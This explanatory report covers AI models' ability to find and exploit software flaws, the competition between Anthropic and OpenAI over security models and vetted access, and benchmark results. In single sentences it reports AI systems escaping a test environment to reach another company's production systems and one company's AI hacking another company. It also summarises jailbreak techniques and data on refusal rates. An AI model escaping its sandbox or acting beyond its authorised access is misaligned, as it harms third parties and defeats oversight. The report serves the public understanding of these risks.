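# Cybersecurity as a Field of Competition Between Leading AI Developers, and Its Consequences for National Security

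## What does it mean for an AI model to find and exploit software flaws?

Cybersecurity is the work of protecting computers, networks and data from people who have no right to use them. Much of it concerns mistakes in software. Large programs nearly always contain mistakes, and a few of these let an outsider read, change or break things the owner meant to protect. Finding them used to take a skilled person weeks. In 2026, general-purpose AI models, which also answer questions and draft letters, became able to do much of this work alone. One of them is Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organizations, in a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic did not train it specifically for hacking. Its hacking ability came from general gains in coding, reasoning and working unsupervised, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos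 Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the company's own account of its tests.

The same skill helps people who want to repair a software flaw and people who want to exploit it. Chris Meserole, speaking for an industry body of leading AI developers, told a committee of the US Congress that such abilities are "inherently dual-use" (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). For that reason, the ability is both a product that companies compete to sell and a national security concern.

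### From a flaw to an installed fix

In a hypothetical example, a company sells a program that runs on hospital servers. Bedside monitors use it to check that their connection works. The monitor sends a short text and a number giving the text's length, and the server sends that many characters back. The programmer assumed that the number would always be right. If someone sends a five-letter word but gives its length as five thousand, the server returns the word followed by whatever lies next to it in memory, which might include a doctor's password.

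The missing check is a vulnerability, or flaw, which is a mistake in software or hardware that lets someone make the system do what its owner forbids. Nothing has happened to the hospital yet, and nothing may happen for years. Many of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues found with Mythos Preview were ten or twenty years old. An exploit is a working method or program that uses the flaw to gain access or control. Here it would collect passwords from the server's replies and log in with one. A proof of concept only demonstrates that the flaw is real, for instance with one request that brings back too many characters. The company needs little more than that to start a repair.

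Security specialists call a flaw a zero-day while the software's maker does not know of it, because the maker has had zero days to work on a fix. Until a fix exists, even a careful hospital has nothing to install. After someone detects an attack that uses a zero-day, the flaw still stays open for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34, according to figures cited in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026).

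Suppose an honest outside researcher finds the hospital flaw first. If she publishes it, attackers will learn of it before the hospitals can protect themselves, but if she keeps quiet, the hospitals will stay exposed. The usual solution is coordinated disclosure, in which she tells the maker privately and tells the public only after the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency (NSA) helped write a guide to the procedure. CISA is the civilian agency that helps protect government networks and services such as power and water. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and also protects the government's most sensitive systems.

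CISA's guide *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) recommends that the company answer the researcher within a set time, such as two or three business days. The company's staff judge how serious the flaw is, and its programmers write a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw. In the example, the patch could be a single line that compares the stated length with the real one. The researcher checks that the patch works, and the programmers look for the same mistake elsewhere in their code. Then the company tells its customers what to install.

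The public notice carries a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. CVE is an international catalog with one record for each publicly disclosed flaw. The CVE Program's *About CVE* explains that these records let professionals be sure they are discussing the same issue. A record usually names the finder as well, so the catalog is useful for studying who discovers what. It is a delayed and partial measure, though, because it omits flaws that have been found but not yet made public.

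People disagree in individual cases about how long a flaw should stay secret. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* allows the agency to publish a flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to reach a software maker that does not respond, whether or not a patch exists. Anthropic set itself a limit of 90 days plus 45 for publishing the details behind its Mythos Preview findings. Waiting longer is not always safer because, as CISA and its partners point out, an attacker may find the same flaw independently, and each additional person who knows about it can leak it.

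The researcher may also earn money, since many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for valid reports. By Mosk's count, about 7,200 people and teams outside the software makers received credit for at least one flaw in 2024.

None of this protects a hospital that does not install the patch, and some will put it off because it may mean taking a server out of service. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old and new versions to see where the check was missing. Specialists call a flaw that is public but not yet widely patched an N-day. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises on network defense, joined four allied governments in listing the 15 flaws that attackers used most routinely in 2023. Most had begun as zero-days, the trade association ADS Group reported in *UK and allies warn of cyber attack vulnerabilities*. But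 attackers continue to succeed with flaws up to two years after disclosure because organizations have not installed the updates, according to New Zealand's NCSC in *Whakataunga 5 Judgement 5*.

### How a model searches for a flaw

A language model on its own only produces text. For security work, developers run it as an agent, using software called a scaffold that lets the model open files, run commands and read the results before it decides on the next step. In a simple version of this setup, Carlini and colleagues placed a program and its source code in a container, a sealed-off environment with no internet connection. They gave the model a paragraph amounting to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program" and left it to work.

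On the hospital program, the work would go roughly like this. The model reads the code that receives messages from the monitors, a promising place to look because the data come from outside. It finds that the program copies the stated number of characters, but finds no line that compares that number with the text. This is still a guess, since the check could be somewhere else. To test it, the model runs its private copy of the program, sends a message with a wrong length and examines the reply. If the server rejects the message, the guess was wrong and the model returns to the code, perhaps adding a few lines that print what the program is doing. If too many characters come back, the guess was right, and the model writes a report with a proof of concept and the steps to reproduce the flaw, or a full exploit if the user asked for one and the model can build it.

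Running the program tests whether a suspected flaw is real. This matters because language models make confident mistakes, and a maintainer who receives hundreds of wrong reports is worse off than before. For errors in the handling of memory, like the one in the example, a tool called AddressSanitizer detects when a program touches memory it should not. When Carlini's team sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 reports produced by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, all 112 proved to be real. The team concentrated on memory errors partly because they are easy to verify. Other flaws can't be detected this way. For example, a program might show a nurse a record that only a doctor should see without making any memory error, and only someone who knows the hospital's rules could recognize the flaw. The very low rate of false reports may not carry over to flaws of that type.

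A real program may have thousands of files, so the search also has to be organized. The team had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a flaw, then started separate copies of the model on different files, beginning with the highest rated. Another copy read each finished report and judged whether the flaw was real and important. Human specialists checked the most serious reports before the maintainers saw them. Human reviewers gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed.

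Most runs find nothing important. The run that found the worst flaw in one operating system cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000, and nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. The total is therefore a fairer measure of what the discovery cost, although the runs also produced several dozen other findings.

Security researchers have long automated the search for flaws with fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program millions of random inputs and checks for crashes. Fuzzing requires no understanding of the code and has found a great many flaws, but it is less effective at finding those triggered only by a rare combination of conditions. Mythos Preview found flaws in programs that had been fuzzed for years.

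### Finding flaws, building exploits and attacking networks

A claim that a model "can hack" may refer to any of three abilities. In the hospital example, finding a flaw means noticing the missing check. Building an exploit means reliably getting a usable password out of the server. Carrying an attack through a network means getting from that server to the machine that holds the patient records, past any other logins and protections in between. A model can be good at one of these and poor at the next, and evaluators test them in different ways.

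The common test of finding flaws is a hacking exercise called capture the flag. The organizers build a small system with a weakness and hide a piece of text, the flag, behind it. The model succeeds if it retrieves the text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a set of these exercises graded from beginner to expert level. The exercises usually also require a simple exploit, so they do not measure finding flaws in isolation. They are also artificial, because the organizers guarantee that there is a flaw to find. And if a test relies on flaws that are already public, a model may have memorized the answer in training. Carlini's team therefore turned to searching real software for zero-days, which no model can have memorized. Irregular, an outside evaluator, describes a similar test on real software and hardware in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, and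 runs it alongside smaller exercises.

Exploit benchmarks start from a known flaw. The difficulty is getting past the defenses of modern software, which may shuffle the layout of memory each time a program starts or isolate one part of a program from the rest. ExploitBench, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the component that runs web page code in the Chrome browser. The model receives the vulnerable version and the patch, and automatic checks record which of 16 steps toward full control it achieves. The checks repeat the attack under different memory layouts, so an attack that works only because the model guessed a memory address does not count. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier tests mostly stopped at the proof of concept, which does not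 establish that an attacker could do harm. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests models and AISI's closest counterpart, also uses ExploitBench.

A second benchmark, ExploitGym, covers 898 patched flaws. Mythos Preview captured the flag in 226 tasks, but it used the flaw being tested in only 157 of them and got in some other way in the rest. The difference would not matter to an attacker, but it makes the total a less reliable measure of how well the model can exploit a given flaw.

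A model can be much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws in Firefox, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times on the same task, but it too has found flaws it could not exploit. The number of flaws a model finds is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous it is.

To test attacks on whole networks, evaluators use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several computers. Such an attack may not need an unknown flaw, since a stolen password is often enough, but it does require persistence over a long chain of actions. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. *Cyber Range Design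 at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that such ranges were built because capture-the-flag exercises were too simple and represented defensive monitoring poorly. The first ranges did not fully solve these problems, because they simulated small, undefended networks to which the attacker already had access, and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, is much closer to a well-protected company's network. It has security software on its machines and no deliberately planted way in, and the NCSC helped to review its design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took it over in every completed run. However, no human defenders were watching, and a setup error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Mathur, in *OpenAI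 GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, rightly distinguishes between entering a network and starting inside it. The result is strong evidence that these models can take over a hardened network once they have a foothold, but much weaker evidence that they can gain that foothold or avoid detection by a competent security team. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

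### Safeguards and model weights

AISI ran the Zero Energy test with the models' safeguards switched off to measure what the models can do. Safeguards are the trained refusals, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Ordinary customers get a version with these restrictions in place. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it trains the model to refuse forbidden requests, monitors usage, and applies stricter limits to accounts that look risky. But harmful and legitimate requests can be identical. The hospital's own engineer and a thief would both ask the model to look for flaws in the same program, so a refusal that stops the thief also stops the engineer.

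A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging requests to get past a model's safeguards. For example, someone might present an attack as a classroom exercise or split it into pieces that look harmless separately. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but about one request in twelve still got through, and an attacker can try more than once. Monitoring matters because it gives the developer a chance to notice repeated attempts and close the account.

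All of these measures depend on the model running on computers the developer controls. A model consists of its weights, the numbers learned in training, and whoever holds the weights can run the model. On their own machines they can leave out the filters and monitoring, and with some further training they can weaken the refusals. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights. This helps defenders, since a hospital could examine its own software without sending the code to an outside company. But the developer cannot take the weights back or cut off a user who turns out to be a criminal. Meserole warned that a rival can also train a new model on the answers of a stronger one, which passes on the abilities without the safeguards, and then release the new model to everyone.

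## Why do the leading AI companies compete in cybersecurity, and how?

Most of the competition in 2026 has been between Anthropic and OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. Both have released increasingly capable models, kept the strongest hacking abilities from the general public, and offered them to vetted security professionals. This practice, known as trusted access, is a precaution against misuse. It also gives each company something to sell, and gives banks, software makers and governments a reason to seek its favor.

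### How the rivalry developed

Government contests and corporate research preceded the competition between leading AI companies in cybersecurity. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest for automated hacking systems about ten years ago. Its later AI Cyber Challenge ran for two years and ended in August 2025. By then, the competing systems could find, exploit and patch flaws in real open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read and reuse) without human help (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026).

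Google's agent Big Sleep, a joint project of its AI laboratory DeepMind and its security research team Project Zero, found its first flaw in real software in late 2024. In July 2025 it found a critical flaw in the database engine SQLite that only attackers had known about, in time for it to be patched before anyone exploited it. Google described this as the first time an AI agent had directly stopped a real-world attempt to exploit a flaw.

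These were specialized projects, but general-purpose models soon became good at the same work. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in capture-the-flag exercises in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for programmers, scored 76% in November. OpenAI said it would plan as though every new model might reach the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules on which abilities require stronger safeguards. A model is High if it can build working zero-day exploits that attack well-defended systems remotely, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy break-ins at companies or industrial sites.

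GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company called this a precaution and said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate attacks, Fortune (2026) reported. On the same day, OpenAI started a pilot program, Trusted Access for Cyber, to reduce refusals for users who verified their identity. Restrictions meant to stop criminals had also hindered legitimate work, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). OpenAI also promised $10 million in credits for using its models to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

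Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on April 7 drew far more attention, partly because of the companies involved. Project Glasswing had twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists up to $100 million in credits for participants and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Restrictions that predate the program barred companies controlled from China or Russia. Mosk points out that independent researchers could use only public models.

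OpenAI responded a week later with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its existing model with extra training for security work and fewer restrictions. Its new abilities included examining compiled software, the form in which most programs reach their users, without the source code. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI also promised to extend the access program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Two days later, the company named supporters including Cisco and CrowdStrike, both already Glasswing partners. On the same day, Anthropic publicly released Claude Opus 4.7, which was less capable at hacking than Mythos Preview, according to CRN's *Anthropic-OpenAI Race Obscures The Real Cybersecurity Breakdown*.

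The two companies presented these programs as reflecting different philosophies. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026), which seemed to be a remark about Glasswing. But OpenAI also limited its most permissive model to vetted organizations and researchers, and the press had noticed by the end of April. AppSec Santa (2026), a security practitioner's newsletter, quotes the TechCrunch headline: "After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too."

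In May OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure. An unnamed source in Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) said the model was about as capable as Mythos Preview. On May 11 OpenAI grouped its security models, a code-scanning tool and a network of partners under the name Daybreak. IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* lists Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among the launch partners. All three were also in Glasswing, so the largest security companies are evidently willing to take part in both programs.

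Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organizations on June 2. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing members. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has safeguards that pass risky requests about cybersecurity and biology to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 lacks some of them. Three days after the release, a US export order led the company to switch both off for most of the rest of the month.

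The exchange continued through the second half of the year. On August 10 OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber and divided Daybreak into two tiers, Blue and Red. Eleven days later Anthropic put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, its product for scanning a company's code. On September 1 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the level above High. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Anthropic expanded its own vetting program in October and moved Glasswing's members into the highest tier. In November it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and by the end of that month OpenAI was offering GPT-6.2 Astra through Daybreak.

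Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic in developing AI, but they also use its Mythos Preview model through Glasswing and sell access to Claude through their cloud services. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber has also found two flaws in V8, a component of Google's Chrome browser, that an attacker could combine to escape one of its protections. Google issued a fix after OpenAI reported them. According to IANS's *Vulnerability-Finding AI Races Toward Commodity Status* (2026), Microsoft also offers MDASH, software that runs models from several developers together so that a customer does not depend on one of them. Meta entered the discussion because of an incident rather than a product, when it disclosed in August that its AI had hacked another company.

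### What the companies gain

The simplest explanation for this activity is that any company trying to build the best programming model will also produce one that is good at hacking. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* explains Mythos Preview this way, saying that a model that understands a complex program well enough to change it can also see where it will break. The jump in OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores came with a coding model, which fits this explanation.

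A better test is to compare a general model with a version of it trained for hacking. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the general model GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to find zero-days and develop chains of exploits. The specialized model did better on ExploitGym and on an internal test of finding and rating new flaws. It did worse on a test that also graded the written report, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short. Under the standard limit on the number of steps, the general model also did better on ExploitBench, which leaves more of the target's defenses switched on. Special training thus brought a mixed and fairly modest improvement, and most of the ability was already in the general model.

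Hacking ability first appeared because the models learned to code, but the companies decide how much further to develop it. Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" in Claude Opus 4.7, ITPro reported, so its researchers must have thought that hacking skill could be at least partly separated from coding skill. OpenAI, by contrast, has deliberately added hacking skill.

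Hacking is also easy to score. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check for success, and it can easily check whether a model has captured a flag or crashed a program. Clear scores are useful in advertising too. In June, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, against 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Anthropic had used CyberGym in April to show how far Mythos Preview was ahead of its next-best model. Automatic scoring helps to explain why progress has been fast and why companies like to publish it, but not why they chose security in particular, since mathematics and ordinary programming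 are about as easy to check.

Money explains that better. After using their free credits, Glasswing participants were to pay $25 for every million tokens (the word fragments that models process) they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 for every million it produced. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 each cost less than half as much, at $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output. In June, Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* still ranked Mythos Preview as the most expensive major model. Claude Security scans are also billed by the token. OpenAI helps security companies build its models into their own products. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* cites Check Point, which uses the models to work out which flaws attackers could exploit, and Cisco, which is testing them in its scanners.

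The credits serve the same purpose. A company that spends months building its security work around a free model has a good reason to start paying for it when the credits run out. And $100 million in credits at list price costs Anthropic less than $100 million, unless it sells at no margin. None of this proves that security earns either company much, since a product line shows only what a company hopes to sell. But demand seems strong. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that both companies were then considering a stock market listing.

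Building models that are good at hacking also gets a company attention from the US government. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it wrote that it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. It added that such abilities are another reason why the US and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. This argument suits an American AI company because it makes the company's success a matter of national security. But the government's attention has not always been welcome. The export order in June applied to the company that had done the most to involve officials, and OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to selected partners first, at the administration's request. The companies have gained influence but also come under more supervision, and it is not clear that they have benefited overall.

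The companies' own rules require them to take some interest in cybersecurity. OpenAI has to decide whether a new model is High or Critical before it can know which safeguards its framework requires. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, covers tests under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy as well as tests of cybersecurity skills. But a duty to measure hacking ability doesn't require a company to increase it or sell it. The frameworks explain why the companies know so much about what their models can do, but revenue is the more convincing explanation for their decision to build special versions and charge for them.

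### Are the warnings of danger publicity?

A company that announces its new product is too dangerous for ordinary customers is also advertising how powerful the product is. Woodward and Rogoyski, two academics at the University of Surrey, suggest that some of the developers' warnings might count as "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt", an old computer-industry term for marketing through fear. They argue that training a leading model is enormously expensive and that the developers have borrowed and raised money far ahead of their earnings. According to a memo leaked from Google in 2023, no AI company has a "moat", a lasting advantage that would keep competitors out. If so, each company depends on investors continuing to believe that it is ahead, and a frightening model is good evidence that it is.

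This establishes a motive to exaggerate, but Woodward and Rogoyski do not show that any particular claim was false. The rest of their paper treats the models' hacking ability as real enough to worry governments.

Anthropic's stated reason for the restricted release, according to Cheng and colleagues, was that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and combine those into a complete attack. This concerned the company more than the model's skill at finding flaws. Anthropic might say this to promote its model whether or not it was true, so outside tests matter more. The AI Security Institute, which has no stake in Anthropic's sales, judged the model a step up from its predecessors, in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. OpenAI's later decision to put similar restrictions on its own strongest models is also informative, because it had a commercial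 interest in calling its rival's caution overblown, and Matin's remark came close to that.

OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards. Rivals in this market respond to each other within days, so a delay of several weeks puts a company at a disadvantage. That makes it harder to argue that OpenAI had merely seen good marketing and copied it.

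There is better evidence for a milder charge, that the danger is real but the companies describe it in the most dramatic terms available. Before the launch of Mythos Preview, a badly configured website exposed a draft Anthropic blog post. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that the draft warned of coming models able to exploit flaws "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders". The text was a draft of a public announcement, so it does not show what the company privately believed. Its forecast was also very confident, given that the contest between attackers and defenders had hardly begun.

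Some practitioners were more skeptical. Jake Williams, a security specialist who advises clients of the research firm IANS, said in July that the differences between models were "limited at best" for people searching their own code or open-source code. His colleague Jeff Brown said there was no public evidence yet of an AI breaking into closed production systems on its own. That changed later in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face.

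In early June, CyberScoop reported that Anthropic would not release Mythos-class models to the public because adequate safeguards did not exist. A week later, Anthropic reversed this position and released Fable 5. It had already said in April that it eventually aimed for wide release once safeguards were ready, and Fable 5's safeguards were strict enough to annoy customers. The public record does not settle whether Anthropic was following a sincere plan that moved faster than expected or wanted two months of scarcity followed by a large launch.

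### Who gets access, and on what terms

At first, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about who should choose the defenders. Anthropic picked Glasswing's members itself, giving priority to organizations whose software many people use. It estimated that for most of the partners added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. OpenAI wanted objective criteria and automated identity checks, and argued that no company should centrally decide who gets to defend themselves.

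By the end of November, the programs had come to look much alike. The table is based on the instructions for applicants in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's Daybreak help page.

| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Entry tier | Defense Access, for organizations and individuals: incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | Blue, for organizations, governments and adult individuals: similar defensive work |
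| Offensive testing | Red Team Access, for organizations only, up to 75 users: authorized break-in tests and exploit development | Red, for approved businesses only: advanced security assessments and vulnerability research |
| Narrowest access | Specialized Access, up to 25 users: tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | GPT-6 Cyber, for Red members with a separate approval |
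| Models | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models in every tier, with fewer blocks in the higher ones | Blue: fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models. Red: also on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and the Cyber models |
| Work for clients | Needs a separate approval, and clients may not prompt the model | Not allowed, except through a partner program |

The programs differ mainly in what the lower tier gets. Anthropic gives every tier its strongest security models and varies what members may do with them. OpenAI varies both the permitted uses and the model. In September it said that Blue members would get Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities after an initial group of testers. At the end of November, OpenAI still applied Astra's standard safeguards to Blue members unless their organization also had approval for Red. An independent researcher can therefore use Mythos 5.2 with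 reduced safeguards for defensive work but can't get the equivalent from OpenAI's newest models, even though OpenAI was the company that campaigned for broad access.

OpenAI tested how many advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting around a login, its models carry out at each access tier. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 1.5% with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.5-Cyber carried out 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, carried out 95.0%. Blue is almost useless for offensive testing, though it may still help a great deal with everyday defensive tasks, which the test did not cover. One of the published examples asks for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password store and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome, and whether a model should supply it has to depend on who is asking.

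Both companies therefore check identity. An individual applying to Anthropic needs a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organization supplies its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm must also show a professional accreditation, a recent CVE credit or something similar. A smaller firm without these can offer two certified testers, a year-old business registration and evidence of recent work. OpenAI weighs the intended use as well as identity.

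Members must also meet security rules, because a criminal who stole an account would gain the access that vetting is meant to prevent. Since September 1, OpenAI has required individual members to use hardware security keys, small devices that confirm who is logging in. Anthropic requires background checks and company-controlled devices in its two higher tiers. It and the US government now jointly review every application for Specialized Access, which covers the most dangerous work.

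Membership itself costs little. An earlier version of Anthropic's program page described it as free, and members pay for a subscription or tokens like other customers. OpenAI tells applicants that a purchase or contract alone does not guarantee access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a $35 million fund, created in August in addition to the Glasswing credits, for organizations that help secure open-source software. In the same announcement, Anthropic proposed a way to avoid much of the vetting. Customers who receive only a finished patch or security alert, and never interact with the model, cannot ask it for an exploit. Anthropic's partners are building Mythos 5 into their products this way.

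The most common complaint is that the models refuse legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been meeting high refusal rates from all the leading models. Anthropic said that Fable 5 would hand a request to the weaker model in under 5% of sessions, but that is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about exploits. The rate for a security team could be many times higher. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intended and might even interrupt long tasks unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI also conceded that the limits would stop some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses.

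Vetting reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. AppSec Santa describes its author being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved for the Cyber Verification Program the same afternoon. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It warns that approved members will still have some permitted work refused. Neither company lets individuals apply for the tier meant for exploit development, however skilled they are. This most affects independent researchers, who may need a working exploit to convince a software maker that a flaw is serious.

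Privacy is another difficulty. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to look for misuse, and its verification program requires data retention with limited exceptions. Those records may describe unpatched flaws in a security team's own systems. Forrester's analysts also saw a risk that data kept for safety monitoring might one day be visible to a government.

Members can also lose access after they have come to rely on it. In August, several users reported this in a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026). One had held Blue access for more than a month before losing it to a technical fault that, by the user's account, OpenAI confirmed. The company asked the user to verify again, and the new check returned a "definitive eligibility result" of ineligible, which support staff said they could not change.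 Another user reported losing access on August 19, a day after it had worked normally. These individual accounts don't show how many people were affected, but they expose a weakness in automated vetting, which OpenAI had promoted as fairer than choosing members by hand. An apparently legitimate user could find nobody able to correct a mistake.

Anthropic also reserves the right to restrict or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. IANS advises security teams to build tools that let them switch between companies' models at short notice, even though such tools cost more to build and perform somewhat worse.

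## Which developer leads, and by how much?

Anthropic led for roughly four or five months, from April 2026 until the summer, and OpenAI took a clear lead when it released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Google was behind both on the few tests where its models have comparable scores, but those models are no longer its newest. These comparisons rest mainly on tests of exploiting flaws and attacking networks, because researchers have no equally good test of finding flaws.

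### Anthropic moves ahead

Two years before Mythos Preview, the best available models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI described this as continued improvement, but was more impressed by the model's performance on "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, came next and averaged 16.

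AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might have got further. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates a site with industrial equipment. But it got stuck on the site's ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

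About a month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in 3. With so few attempts, two equally good models could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Mythos Preview also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no other model had done. Together the two results favor Anthropic, but the size of its lead can't be stated precisely.

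AISI's shorter exercises could not separate Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each exercise, then works out the length at which a model still succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that it was doubling every 8 months for the best models, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than even the faster trend predicted. But only six of the exercises would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI lifted a limit on tokens.

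### A harder test of exploitation

ExploitBench separated the models much more clearly. Each model receives a vulnerable version of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, along with the patch and a short description of the flaw, but no proof of concept. It has to write a script that takes control of the engine when run. The model can rebuild and debug its own copy of V8 and submit any number of scripts within a limit of 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking followed by one action.

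The 16 steps record how far the model gets. The easiest is to run the lines of code that the patch changed, which the patch itself identifies. The script then has to trigger the flaw, for instance by crashing the vulnerable version but not the fixed one. It must next gain control of memory inside V8's sandbox, an isolated area meant to contain the damage from such flaws, and then of memory outside it. In the last step, the script runs code of the attacker's choosing. Automatic checks use secrets that change every time. For example, to test whether a script can read outside the sandbox, the grading program hides a random number there and accepts only a script that returns it.

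*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gave nine models three attempts at each of the 41 flaws and counted the furthest point reached. The table gives the number of flaws for four of the models when they received no coaching during the task.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside the sandbox | Got outside the sandbox | Ran own code | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
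| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |

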